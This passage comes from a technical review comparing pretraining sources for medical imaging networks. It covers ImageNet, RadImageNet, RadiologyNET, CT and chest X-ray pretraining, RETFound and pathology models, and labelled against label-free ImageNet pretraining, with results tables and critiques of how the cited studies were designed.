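| 480 | 0.0001, 30 passes | 62.8 ± 6.9 | 64.3 ± 7.7 |
| 480 | 0.00001, 200 passes | 64.9 ± 7.2 | 62.7 ± 9.1 |

RadImageNet scored higher on both versions with the original settings, and ImageNet scored higher on both with the new settings. All four gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, so none is convincing on its own. Using the full dataset lowered every score by about 20 points, far more than the difference between RadImageNet and ImageNet.

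Frees and colleagues found a similar reversal in a study that began as a Stanford course project. They first ran 176 short experiments on knee ligament tears and breast ultrasound, with all pretrained layers frozen and only five passes through the data. RadImageNet raised AUC by 0.016 on average, mostly because of the knee results. Changing the new layers on top of the network mattered much more, with a single linear layer scoring 0.31 lower than a small convolutional classifier.

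They then chose the best settings, unfroze the last five groups of layers and trained for 30 passes. This time the networks pretrained on ImageNet scored higher on both tasks, with AUCs of 0.997 against 0.959 for the knee and 0.964 against 0.889 for the breast. RadImageNet had helped the knee networks learn quickly at first, but their scores then levelled off. But the test sets had only 103 and 78 images, and the 95% interval for the breast difference runs from 0.0005 to 0.15.

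The ranking also changed with the software. Mei and colleagues published separate RadImageNet weights for two programming frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. When Frees and colleagues tested frozen InceptionV3 networks on ligament tears, RadImageNet had a higher validation AUC than ImageNet in TensorFlow (0.833 against 0.819) but a lower one in PyTorch (0.746 against 0.778). They found that training with the PyTorch RadImageNet weights for this network was highly unstable.

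Training time can also explain an apparent advantage. *ProtoCAM* (2026) trained ResNet50 to classify breast ultrasound images from few examples. After 40 passes, the macro-F1 score was 90.96% with ImageNet weights and 87.87% with RadImageNet weights. After 80 passes, the RadImageNet network reached 90.79%. The difference in training time is clearer than ImageNet's remaining lead of 0.17 points, which the paper calls "noticeable".

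### RadiologyNET and a larger comparison

A third source, RadiologyNET, comes from a hospital in Rijeka, Croatia. To label the hospital's archive without paying specialists to review every image, Napravnik, Hržić and colleagues (2024), in *Building RadiologyNET*, converted each image, the technical information in its file and the written diagnosis into lists of numbers. An algorithm then grouped similar cases, and the groups served as labels. The version used for pretraining has 1.9 million images in 36 groups, and more than half of the images are CT. *Lessons learned from RadiologyNET foundation models for transfer learning in medical radiology* reports that networks pretrained on it generally performed about as well as ImageNet networks, with some advantages when resources were limited.

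In October 2026, Kršul and colleagues, from the same university group, compared all three sources with a random start. They fine-tuned every layer of five networks, with ten runs for each combination. RadImageNet weights were available for only three of the networks, whose average F1 scores were:

| Task | Network | Random start | ImageNet | RadiologyNET | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type, CT | ResNet50 | 0.516 | 0.913 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
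| | InceptionV3 | 0.802 | 0.887 | 0.838 | 0.328 |
| | DenseNet121 | 0.787 | 0.861 | 0.913 | 0.170 |
| Brain tumour type, MRI | ResNet50 | 0.922 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.934 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.956 |
| | DenseNet121 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.260 |
| Fractures, X-ray | ResNet50 | 0.907 | 0.934 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.904 | 0.935 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| | DenseNet121 | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.923 | 0.873 |

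Across all five networks, ImageNet pretraining scored highest in 12 of the 15 combinations of network and task. RadiologyNET pretraining was best in the other three, all on chest CT, where MobileNetV3's F1 score was 0.855 with RadiologyNET and 0.665 with ImageNet. Chest CT had the smallest training set, about 660 images, and was the closest match to RadiologyNET's images. Kršul and colleagues didn't vary these two factors separately, so it's unclear whether matching the type of scan caused the improvement.

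RadImageNet scored significantly lower than ImageNet in all nine comparisons, and some of its scores were low enough to suggest a technical problem. On brain MRI, DenseNet121 failed in nine of ten runs with RadImageNet weights, although it scored 0.973 when trained from random weights. During training, the RadImageNet version's validation scores had risen towards those of the other pretrained networks, so a fault in the weights, or in how the trained network was saved or tested, is more likely than a lack of useful features. Kršul and colleagues also suspect a problem with the weights or the fine-tuning.

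ResNet50 gives a fairer comparison because it trained normally from all three sources. ImageNet's lead over RadImageNet was five points on chest CT and between one and two points on the other tasks. Kršul and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, which Mei and colleagues suggest for full fine-tuning, and this addresses one objection to the earlier replication. But they used that rate for every source and stopped training early, which may not have suited RadImageNet. They also gave the RadImageNet networks a different output section from the others.

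The fracture scores hide a larger difference. The published accuracy, precision and recall fit together only if F1 treats "no fracture" as the positive class. About 82% of the images show no fracture, so a program that never found one would still score 0.90. Working backwards from ResNet50's average figures gives the approximate share of fractures that each version found:

| ResNet50's starting weights | Fractures found | False alarms on normal X-rays |
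|---|---|---|
| Random start | 30% | 5% |
| RadiologyNET | 34% | 2% |
| RadImageNet | 47% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 63% | 5% |

The one-point difference in F1 corresponds to the ImageNet network finding 16 or 17 more of every 100 fractures than the RadImageNet network. The ImageNet network also raised a few more false alarms, so moving the cut-off could narrow this gap slightly.

Near-duplicate images probably also raised the brain scores for every source. Neighbouring MRI slices of one patient look nearly the same, and shrinking the images made nine test images identical to training images. Kršul and colleagues moved those nine into the training set, but they checked only for exact copies, so slices that differ by a few pixels could remain in both sets. This overlap may also explain why most pretrained networks scored above 0.95, which makes them hard to tell apart.

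The ten runs also used the same test images and differed only in their random seed. The significance tests therefore show that the rankings are stable for those images, but not that they would hold for new patients.

The main result is somewhat more credible because its authors helped create RadiologyNET and still found ImageNet better in most cases. But RadImageNet can give the best model. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* compared it with ImageNet in ResNet50 and InceptionV3 networks that classified bone tumours on X-rays. The networks were trained on patients from one centre and tested on patients from three others. The strongest model was pretrained on RadImageNet, according to the news report *AI Trained on Medical Images Classifies Bone Tumours*. This is notable because RadImageNet contains no X-rays and most of the other comparisons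 tested networks on data from the same source as their training images.

### A brain MRI study with mismatched networks

Abedini, Rahimi and Vaziri (2025), in *General vs Domain-Specific CNNs*, report one of the largest gaps in ImageNet's favour. They trained three networks to tell apart three types of brain tumour and scans without one:

| Network | Pretrained on | Accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
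| DenseNet121 | RadImageNet | 68% | 88.0 |
| EfficientNetV2S | ImageNet | 85% | 96.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 93% | 98.5 |

Abedini and colleagues conclude that general pretraining works better than medical pretraining when data are scarce. But each network has a different design, and both ImageNet networks are newer than DenseNet121, the medically pretrained one. Design alone can have a large effect, since the two ImageNet networks differ by eight points in accuracy. Comparing the medical network with a DenseNet121 pretrained on ImageNet would have separated the effect of the pretraining data from that of the design.

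Kršul and colleagues' brain MRI results include that control. Their DenseNet121 scored 0.990 with ImageNet weights and 0.260 with RadImageNet weights, so an outdated design probably doesn't explain the low score in Abedini and colleagues' study. The cause may be a problem with the RadImageNet weights for this network, although the two studies may have used different versions.

Abedini and colleagues' training method could also have contributed to the result. They first trained the new output layer alone, then unfroze only the last layers and trained for at most ten passes at a learning rate of 0.00001. If RadImageNet networks need higher rates and longer training, this schedule put them at a disadvantage. The dataset was also not especially small, with 8,582 images for training and validation. The study is poor evidence that medical images are worse for pretraining than photographs.

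### What else differs between the sources

The three collections also differ in more than the kind of image they contain:

| | ImageNet | RadImageNet | RadiologyNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.28 million | 1.35 million | 1.9 million |
| Labels | 1,000 | 165 | 36 |
| Basis of the labels | Objects in the picture | Radiologists' findings | Automatic grouping |
| Colour | Yes | No | No |
| Origin | Internet | One outpatient centre | One hospital |

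Mei and colleagues suggest that grey images could help a network learn more general low-level filters. But a network trained only on grey images learns nothing about colour, which may explain some of RadImageNet's poor results on skin lesions and tissue slides. Those results don't show that ImageNet is better for CT or MRI.

RadImageNet also has about a sixth as many labels as ImageNet. With 165 classes, training can push the final features in at most 164 independent directions, compared with 999 for ImageNet. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, since Huh and colleagues merged ImageNet's classes into 127 and lost little performance on other photographs. RadImageNet's labels may also be less accurate because each image received only one label even if it showed several problems, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge.

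The number of patients may matter more than the number of images. RadImageNet has about ten images per patient, and about 31 per normal examination. Images from one examination add less variety than the same number of separate photographs. ImageNet's advantage could therefore come from the variety of its pictures, even if its everyday labels prepare networks poorly for medicine.

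## How close must medical pretraining data be to the task?

Medical images are most useful for pretraining when they come from the same type of scanner as the target images and show the same part of the body. Poorly matched medical images can be worse than ImageNet, and networks pretrained on chest X-rays have done worse on dental X-rays than networks pretrained on photographs. Even a close match adds little after full fine-tuning on a large labelled dataset. RadImageNet mixes CT, MRI and ultrasound, so it can't be used to measure the effect of matching clearly, but other researchers have pretrained on one kind of image at a time.

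### CT slices against photographs

Jonske, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Why does my medical AI look at pictures of birds?*, collected 12 million CT slices from 90,663 scans at a hospital in Essen, Germany. They pretrained ResNet50 separately on all the slices, on a subset of 1.28 million, and on ImageNet, which has the same number of photographs as the subset has slices. Each time they used SimCLR, which trains a network to match two altered copies of one image without labels, so the pretraining did not use ImageNet's categories.

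They then trained each network four times on every target task, either fine-tuning all the layers or keeping the pretrained ones frozen. Some of the average scores, multiplied by 100:

| Target task | Pretrained layers | Photographs | 1.28 million CT slices | 12 million CT slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body region on CT (accuracy) | Fine-tuned | 93.5 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| | Frozen | 93.1 | 95.1 | 94.9 |
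| Liver outline on CT (Dice) | Fine-tuned | 94.9 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| | Frozen | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| Chest X-ray findings (AUC) | Fine-tuned | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.3 |
| | Frozen | 77.1 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| Brain tumour core on MRI (Dice) | Fine-tuned | 89.5 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| | Frozen | 87.3 | 78.4 | 82.0 |

For the body-region task, Jonske and colleagues report that CT pretraining improved accuracy by 0.44% after full fine-tuning (p = 0.541), 2.07% with a linear probe (p = 0.025) and 1.63% after fine-tuning on 1% of the data (p = 0.114). These are relative gains, equal to 0.4, 1.9 and 1.0 percentage points. They are also estimates for a dataset size that the researchers never used. To compensate for the similarity of neighbouring slices, they interpolated between their two CT networks to estimate how a network would score after pretraining on up to 3.8 times as many slices.

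Only the linear-probe gain is statistically significant. This gain doesn't depend on the interpolation, since the table shows a similar two-point gap between networks that Jonske and colleagues trained. The result for 1% of the data is hard to trust. Accuracy was about 62% with every kind of pretraining and with none, yet pretrained networks reached 90% or more with only 0.1% of the data. Jonske and colleagues suspect an unlucky choice of training images.

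The body-region task is also an unusually favourable test for CT pretraining. The task was to identify the part of the body in each slice, not to find disease, and fine-tuning used the same slices as pretraining. The liver scans are a fairer test because they come from a separate public collection. On those scans, the estimated gains from CT pretraining were 0.30% after full fine-tuning (p = 0.320) and 0.53% with frozen layers (p = 0.119), so both could be due to chance. When Jonske and colleagues inspected about 60 liver images on which the networks' results differed strongly, the CT network often did better along the organ's edges and on pieces of liver that looked detached in a single slice.

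On brain MRI, pretraining on ImageNet worked better than pretraining on an equal number of CT slices, by only 0.4 points after full fine-tuning but by nine points with frozen layers. The CT collection included heads, so missing anatomy can't be the whole explanation. The input format may be part of it. Jonske and colleagues copied each CT slice into three identical channels, whereas the MRI input had a different type of scan in each channel. Photographs also have three different channels, so ImageNet pretraining may have prepared the network better for comparing channels.

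Jonske and colleagues conclude that CT pretraining has an advantage only on CT. But how much it loses on MRI depends heavily on whether the network can adapt, and full fine-tuning removed nearly all of the loss.

### Chest X-rays, chest CT and retinal scans

In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) kept the target task fixed and varied how closely the pretraining images matched it. Krones took a small transformer with ImageNet weights and pretrained it further on 100,000 unlabelled images of one kind: chest X-rays from another hospital, CT slices of the chest, or cross-sections of the retina. The network learned to fill in hidden patches over 1,000 passes through the images.

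Each version then trained for 30 passes on 75,312 labelled chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Krones tested the networks on 14 conditions in other NIH images and on five conditions at hospitals elsewhere. The AUCs are averages over five fine-tuning runs:

| Network and pretraining | NIH | Hanoi | San Juan, Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, random start | 0.751 | 0.779 | 0.848 | 0.689 |
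| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.712 |
| Transformer, random start | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then chest X-rays | 0.804 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then chest CT | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.719 |
| Transformer, ImageNet then retinal scans | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.723 |

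On the NIH images, further pretraining on chest X-rays raised the transformer's AUC by 2.6 points. Pretraining on retinal scans lowered it by 0.5 points, and pretraining on chest CT lowered it by 1.7, even though chest CT shows the same organs as a chest X-ray. The CT images may have been less varied, since Krones counted every slice of a scan as a separate image.

Matching the type of image mattered far more than matching the hospital. When Krones pretrained on the NIH X-rays themselves, the AUC was 0.811, only slightly above the 0.804 from pretraining on X-rays from elsewhere. The results at other hospitals were about equally good.

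X-ray pretraining also had an advantage at all three outside hospitals: 2.6 points in Spain, 2.4 at Stanford and nearly 11 in Hanoi. The Hanoi gain is less certain because the ImageNet transformer's score there had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs. Pretraining on mismatched scans did less consistent harm, lowering the AUC by three to four points in Hanoi but changing it by less than one point at the other two hospitals.

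ResNet50 with ordinary ImageNet weights matched the best of these transformers on the NIH images but did worse elsewhere. Krones didn't pretrain ResNet50 on scans, so the experiment can't show how much a convolutional network would gain from pretraining on data close to the task.

The drop in performance after pretraining on chest CT doesn't prove that a CT slice is less useful than a photograph. Krones also pretrained versions that began with random weights instead of ImageNet's. Their AUCs were 0.797 with chest X-rays, 0.757 with chest CT and 0.774 with retinal scans, close to those of the versions that began with ImageNet weights. The long second round of pretraining had apparently replaced most of what the network had learned from ImageNet, so the comparison was between 100,000 unlabelled scans and nearly 1.3 million labelled photographs. The three kinds of scan are easier to compare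 with one another, because Krones used the same number of images and the same method for each. Pretraining on even the mismatched scans was far better than no pretraining, which gave an AUC of 0.648.

Closely matched pretraining data wasn't sufficient either. A transformer that started with random weights and learned to predict chest X-ray labels, instead of filling in patches, reached only 0.723, well below the ImageNet transformer's 0.778.

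### The 30-pass limit

Krones stopped fine-tuning after 30 passes through the training data, reasoning that it should be a brief adjustment and not a second round of training. Earlier studies had used 200 passes. A short limit favours networks already trained on chest X-rays.

Krones's comparison with published results suggests that the benefit of pretraining on X-rays depends on how long the model is trained. After 30 passes, a larger transformer pretrained without labels on ImageNet had an AUC of 0.780, or 0.807 with further pretraining on X-rays. The published figures for 200 passes are 0.820 and 0.825. The advantage from X-rays shrank from 0.027 to 0.005, but different researchers ran the longer training, and other settings may also have differed.

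The fine-tuning settings could also change the ranking. Krones tested two combinations of learning rate and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). The small transformer pretrained on X-rays from a random start scored 0.804 with the first combination and 0.697 with the second. The larger transformer with both ImageNet and X-ray pretraining did better with the second, scoring 0.807 compared with 0.725 for the first. The main experiment used the same settings for all the transformers, so some of the differences it found may reflect how well those settings suited each starting point.

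### Do chest X-rays prepare a network for teeth?

Rahman and Bagci compared ImageNet with chest X-rays as pretraining data for classifying dental X-rays. Chest X-rays use the same type of imaging as the dental images but show a different part of the body. With DenseNet121, macro-F1 was 0.979 after ImageNet pretraining and 0.937 after chest X-ray pretraining, and the 95% confidence intervals were far apart. The network pretrained on chest X-rays misclassified 4.4% of the images, about three times the 1.5% misclassified after ImageNet pretraining.

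Rahman and Bagci attribute the difference to anatomy, field of view and texture. A chest X-ray covers much of the upper body, while each of their dental images shows mainly one tooth. But they unfroze only the last block of the network, which probably made the mismatch more harmful. In Jonske and colleagues' MRI experiment, a gap that was large with frozen layers nearly disappeared after full fine-tuning. The two dental networks also received differently scaled inputs.

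The ImageNet version transferred well between the two dental clinics. Macro-F1 was 0.974 when Rahman and Bagci trained it on data from Dhaka and tested it on data from Cumilla, and 0.968 in the other direction. Decay was the hardest class to detect. The version trained in Cumilla found an average of 88% of decayed teeth in Dhaka, with wide variation between runs. Rahman and Bagci didn't test the chest version across clinics, so it's unclear whether chest pretraining would make a dental network more or less reliable in a new clinic.

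Sharing one feature with the target was therefore not enough. Chest CT shows the same anatomy as a chest X-ray, and a dental X-ray uses the same kind of radiation, but ImageNet was the better starting point in both cases.

### From CT to MRI in three dimensions

ImageNet is less convenient for whole CT or MRI scans because its photographs are two-dimensional. In *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026) instead pretrained three-dimensional transformers on 10,412 unlabelled CT scans. They compared nine pretraining methods, then fine-tuned the networks to outline organs and tumours on CT and MRI.

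The best method, SMIT, used CT scans to train the network to fill in hidden parts of a scan and to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. Compared with a random start, this raised the Dice score for lung tumours from 0.61 to about 0.73 on CT and from about 0.63 to 0.79 on MRI, so CT pretraining helped on MRI at least as much as on CT. However, the MRI test had only 17 cases, and the two sets of tumours may not have been equally difficult.

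This result is compatible with Jonske and colleagues' finding that CT was a poor pretraining source for MRI. They compared CT with ImageNet, while Jiang and Veeraraghavan compared it with a random start. Pretraining on mismatched scans can work much better than no pretraining but still worse than pretraining on photographs.

The mismatch mattered more when labelled scans were scarce. With five or ten labelled scans for organ outlining, all the networks fell further short of the best score on MRI than on CT. Jiang and Veeraraghavan compared the networks' features before and after fine-tuning. On CT, the best method's lower and middle layers stayed similar, but on MRI all its layers changed considerably. A network pretrained on mismatched data seems to need more labelled examples because it has more to relearn.

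Pretraining helped less as the number of labelled scans grew, even when the pretraining images matched those in the task. With 100 labelled CT scans, a network trained from random weights reached an average Dice score of 0.82 for organs, compared with 0.87 for the best pretrained network. The choice among the nine methods made little difference for CT organs with that many scans.

### Matching the task as well as the images

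The pretraining task can also resemble the target task. Li, Yuille and Zhou (2025) argue in *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* that a network that will have to outline structures should first learn to outline others. They assembled 9,262 CT scans from 88 hospitals, with outlines of 25 organs and other structures. Radiologists produced the outlines by repeatedly correcting a network's predictions.

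Labels greatly reduced the number of scans and the computing time needed for pretraining. A network pretrained for 40 GPU hours on 21 of these labelled scans had a Dice score of 90.4% after fine-tuning on a separate CT collection. One pretrained for 1,152 GPU hours on 5,050 unlabelled scans scored 89.9%.

Some of the structures in that collection had also appeared in the labelled pretraining data, which gave this approach an advantage. Li and colleagues therefore tested structures that the network had never learned to outline:

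| New structures on CT | Pretrained without labels | Pretrained to outline other structures |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Heart and nearby structures | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| Vertebrae | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Three types of pancreatic tumour | 43.4% | 49.7% |

The gain was largest for tumours, the hardest of these tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that outlining teaches a network about boundaries, shapes and textures in general, and that it can apply this knowledge to new structures.

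Pretraining on three-dimensional medical scans doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the same study, U-Net, a standard convolutional network, had an average Dice score of 88.9% for organs when trained from a random start and 92.1% after pretraining on the new labelled scans. Two older publicly available networks from the same family, also pretrained on medical scans, scored 87.8% and 86.9%, both lower than the U-Net trained from a random start. Li and colleagues didn't report how much those two scores varied between runs.

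### Retinal photographs

Eye specialists have a large, closely matched model called RETFound. Its makers trained separate versions on about 904,000 colour photographs of the retina and 736,000 retinal cross-sections, without labels. Isztl and colleagues compared RETFound with smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the most accurate network of each kind:

| Task | Best ImageNet network | Best RETFound network |
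|---|---|---|
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Glaucoma | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Eight categories of retinal cross-section | 98.0% | 97.3% |

RETFound was more accurate only at grading diabetic eye disease, and even there the ImageNet network had a slightly higher F1 score (0.702 against 0.700). On glaucoma, RETFound had lower accuracy but higher F1 and AUC. With only one run per network, these gaps are too small to show which network is better. RETFound also has about 11 times as many weights as the ImageNet networks in the table, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining images.

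Yew, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation*, give stronger evidence because they varied the amount of training data and tested the networks on images from several countries. They compared RETFound with a ResNet50 pretrained on standard ImageNet and two transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

With all the training data, RETFound, which was pretrained on retinal images, and the general-purpose networks detected eye diseases about equally well, with AUCs of 0.938 to 0.966 for RETFound and 0.914 to 0.965 for the others. With 400 images or fewer, RETFound was clearly better than ResNet50 at detecting glaucoma, with AUCs across the tests of 0.738 to 0.990, compared with 0.613 to 0.868 for ResNet50. SwinV2, one of the two transformers, remained comparable to RETFound, so a better general-purpose network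 could make up for the lack of retinal pretraining on this task.

RETFound's clearest advantage was in predicting diseases of the rest of the body from the eye. With only 100 training images, the AUCs were:

| Disease | RETFound | Best reported AUC among the significantly worse ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.648 | 0.612 |
| High blood pressure | 0.705 | 0.648 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.822 | 0.778 |

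With the full datasets, RETFound was no longer distinctly better. The retinal signs of these diseases may be so subtle that a network needs either many labelled examples or pretraining on retinal images to find them.

However, Yew and colleagues trained the ImageNet networks at a fixed learning rate of 0.00001 for 40 passes through the data. With 100 images in batches of 16, that gives only about 280 small weight updates. RETFound used a much higher base learning rate and 50 passes, so some of its advantage on small datasets may come from the training settings.

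RETFound was trained first on ImageNet images and then on retinal images, so comparing it with an ImageNet network measures what retinal images add to photographs rather than whether they can replace them. Most existing retinal models also start from networks trained on photographs, according to *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026).

### Tissue slides

Pathology has even larger models pretrained on its own images. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) lists four, with between 632 million and 1.1 billion weights. Their pretraining sets range from 170,000 to 3.1 million tissue slides, and each slide supplies many small image patches. One of the four, Prov-GigaPath, was pretrained on about 1.3 billion patches, according to *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Learning for Histopathology Patch Embeddings* (2026).

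A close match should matter more in pathology than in most of radiology because pathologists' labels usually apply to a whole slide. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review, describes the usual method, in which a pretrained network turns each small patch into a list of features and a second network combines the lists to classify the slide. Researchers often freeze the first network to save memory and to avoid overfitting to a small number of slides. The frozen network can't adapt to stained tissue, and in Jonske and colleagues' experiments, freezing layers made mismatched pretraining harm performance.

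The review reports that replacing ImageNet pretraining with label-free pretraining on tissue significantly improved performance. *Towards Comprehensive Cellular Characterisation of H&E slides* (2025) found that networks pretrained on pathology images also detected and classified individual cells better than the general-purpose Segment Anything Model, including on slides from an outside source. This isn't a direct comparison with ImageNet pretraining, because the Segment Anything Model was pretrained differently. Pathology models also differ from the usual ImageNet networks in size, design and amount of data, so a gain over those networks can't be credited to the tissue images alone.

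Some tissue tasks may gain little from pretraining on either ImageNet or pathology images. ImageNet pretraining barely helped ResNet50 on Matsoukas and colleagues' large set of lymph-node images, and a pathology model could improve results less there than at a hospital with labels for only a few hundred slides.

Matched pretraining doesn't remove differences between hospitals. In the study of breast lesions, the slides were first processed at a slightly wrong magnification, and their colours were adjusted for all four models with settings that suited only one. Correcting these errors barely changed the results on the original data but changed those at an outside hospital. The problem there was mainly the cut-off for calling a slide positive, and the ranking of the slides was more stable.

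## Are the labels to blame, or the photographs?

Pretraining on ImageNet photographs without their labels usually gives better frozen features for medical images than pretraining with them. After full fine-tuning, the two kinds of network tend to score within a few points of each other, and either can be ahead. This pattern fits a label bias that fine-tuning mostly corrects. However, removing the labels also requires a different training method, so the effect of the labels themselves is hard to isolate.

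### One transformer, with and without labels

The closest match comes from Palés Huix, Ganeshan and colleagues (2023), in *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?*. They compared two transformers of the same design and size, both pretrained on standard ImageNet. One had learned to predict the labels. The other had used DINO, a label-free method that gives altered versions of one photograph to a network and to a slowly changing copy of it, and trains the network to match the copy's output. Palés Huix and colleagues tested both transformers on four medical datasets, with five runs each:

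| Images | Number | Measure | Frozen, labels | Frozen, DINO | Fine-tuned, labels | Fine-tuned, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 3,662 | Kappa | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.904 | 0.886 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | AUC | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions | 25,333 | Recall | 0.513 | 0.588 | 0.823 | 0.775 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | AUC | 0.719 | 0.738 | 0.797 | 0.794 |

DINO beat pretraining with labels on all four tasks when the features were frozen, but fell behind on all four after full fine-tuning. The reversal was largest on skin lesions, where DINO went from 7.5 points ahead to 4.8 behind. On mammograms and chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks nearly tied.

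Palés Huix and colleagues also gave each medical image the diagnosis of its nearest neighbours in feature space, without any further training. DINO did best overall, and the networks pretrained with labels did consistently badly. Yet fine-tuning raised the recall of the transformer pretrained with labels from 0.513 to 0.823 on skin lesions. The network could use earlier layers to recover what its final features lacked, or learn it quickly.

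The labels may not have caused the poor frozen features, since DINO uses a different loss and may alter the photographs differently. If they did, they must also have helped in some way, because the network trained with labels ended up performing better.

In the same study, two convolutional networks scored almost equally after fine-tuning. A ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet's labels scored 0.899 on the retinal images, 0.960 on mammograms, 0.817 on skin lesions and 0.807 on chest X-rays. A ResNet152 pretrained with DINO, which uses no labels, scored 0.898, 0.954, 0.818 and 0.810. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels because the DINO pretraining also used different images, taken from the medical datasets themselves, according to the supplement to *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?*

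### Frozen features in convolutional networks

In *How Transferable are Self-supervised Features in Medical Image Classification Tasks?*, Truong, Mohammadi and Lenga (2021) compared labelled and label-free ImageNet pretraining using between 20 and 50,000 medical images. They conclude that label-free features are richer. But their strongest results come from DINO, a label-free method they used with a transformer, while their labelled network was a ResNet50. Three of the four gains in the abstract therefore compare networks that differ in architecture as well as in their use of labels.

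SimCLR and SwAV give a fairer comparison because they also used ResNet50. Like SimCLR, SwAV works with altered copies of each photograph, but it sorts them into groups of its own making and trains the network to predict one copy's group from another copy. The table gives kappa for the retina and AUC for the other tasks:

| Task and number of training images | Frozen, labels | Frozen, SwAV | Frozen, SimCLR | Fine-tuned, labels | Fine-tuned, SwAV | Fine-tuned, SimCLR |
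|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, 50 | 0.485 | 0.633 | 0.531 | 0.482 | 0.493 | 0.592 |
| Retina, 3,662 | 0.733 | 0.762 | 0.699 | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.826 |
| Lymph-node slides, 500 | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| Lymph-node slides, 50,000 | 0.798 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.862 | 0.855 |
| Pneumonia on X-ray, 50 | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.917 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.920 |
| Pneumonia on X-ray, 5,216 | 0.940 | 0.971 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
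| Chest X-ray findings, 20 | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.525 | 0.590 | 0.557 |
| Chest X-ray findings, 2,414 | 0.711 | 0.723 | 0.698 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.736 |

Truong and colleagues also tested a medium-sized dataset for each task, making 12 combinations of task and size. With frozen features, SwAV beat pretraining with labels in all 12. SimCLR beat it in only eight, losing on the medium and full sets of retinal images and chest X-ray findings. Whether removing the labels improves the features therefore depends on the method that replaces them.

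Anton, Castelli and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer to Medical Imaging?*, compared one ResNet50 pretrained with labels to five pretrained without them. On CheXpert, a set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, linear probes scored 73.5% with features from the labelled model and 74.2% to 75.0% with features from the label-free models. On about 35,000 retinal photographs, the labelled model's features scored 31.5%, and the label-free models' features scored 31.5% to 37.6%.

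Anton and colleagues also tested the networks with 20 labelled images per class, assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average features. The label-free networks did better than the labelled ResNet50 in 32 of 40 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. The clearest exception was age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the centre of the retina, where all five label-free networks did worse. Anton and colleagues suggest that the labelled network benefited because ImageNet photographs also have their subject in the centre. But the label-free networks learned from the same photographs, so this explanation holds only if the labels strengthened the focus on the centre by naming the object there, in which case label bias would have helped.

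Anton and colleagues also tested whether ignoring colour changes, a possible bias of label-free pretraining, hurts performance on stained tissue. They shifted the hue of breast tissue images and measured how similar the features remained, with 1 meaning no change. The similarity was 0.50 for PIRL, a method that shuffles pieces of each photograph, and 0.06 for SimCLR. But the two networks classified these images with similar accuracy, 81.0% and 80.6%. In general, they found no significant relation between ignoring such changes and medical performance.

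### Does the advantage survive fine-tuning?

Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues compared 14 label-free methods with ordinary labelled pretraining, using ResNet50 and ImageNet throughout. They used the same seven tasks and full fine-tuning as in their test of species labels. The training data ranged from 20 retinal photographs to 1.5 million CT images. The table shows five of the methods beside the labelled network, on five tasks. The scores are AUC for the first three tasks and Dice for the two outlining tasks, all multiplied by 100:

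| ImageNet pretraining | 14 chest conditions, X-ray | Tuberculosis, X-ray | Lung clots, CT | Collapsed lung, outline | Retinal vessels, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 81.7 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 67.9 | 79.2 |
| SwAV | 81.9 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 81.8 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 70.4 | 79.5 |
| SimCLR, first version | 81.2 | 94.5 | 95.5 | 70.5 | 79.0 |
| MoCo, second version | 80.5 | 95.6 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 79.2 |
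| PIRL | 80.6 | 93.3 | 89.2 | 66.2 | 79.2 |

When Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues compared 14 label-free models with labelled ones, the label-free network had the higher average in only 42 of the 98 pairings of method and task. It was ahead in 25 of 42 outlining comparisons but just 17 of 56 classification comparisons. Picking the best of 14 after seeing the results favours the label-free side, yet the researchers conclude that label-free models outperform labelled ones because at least three of the 14 had a higher average on every task.

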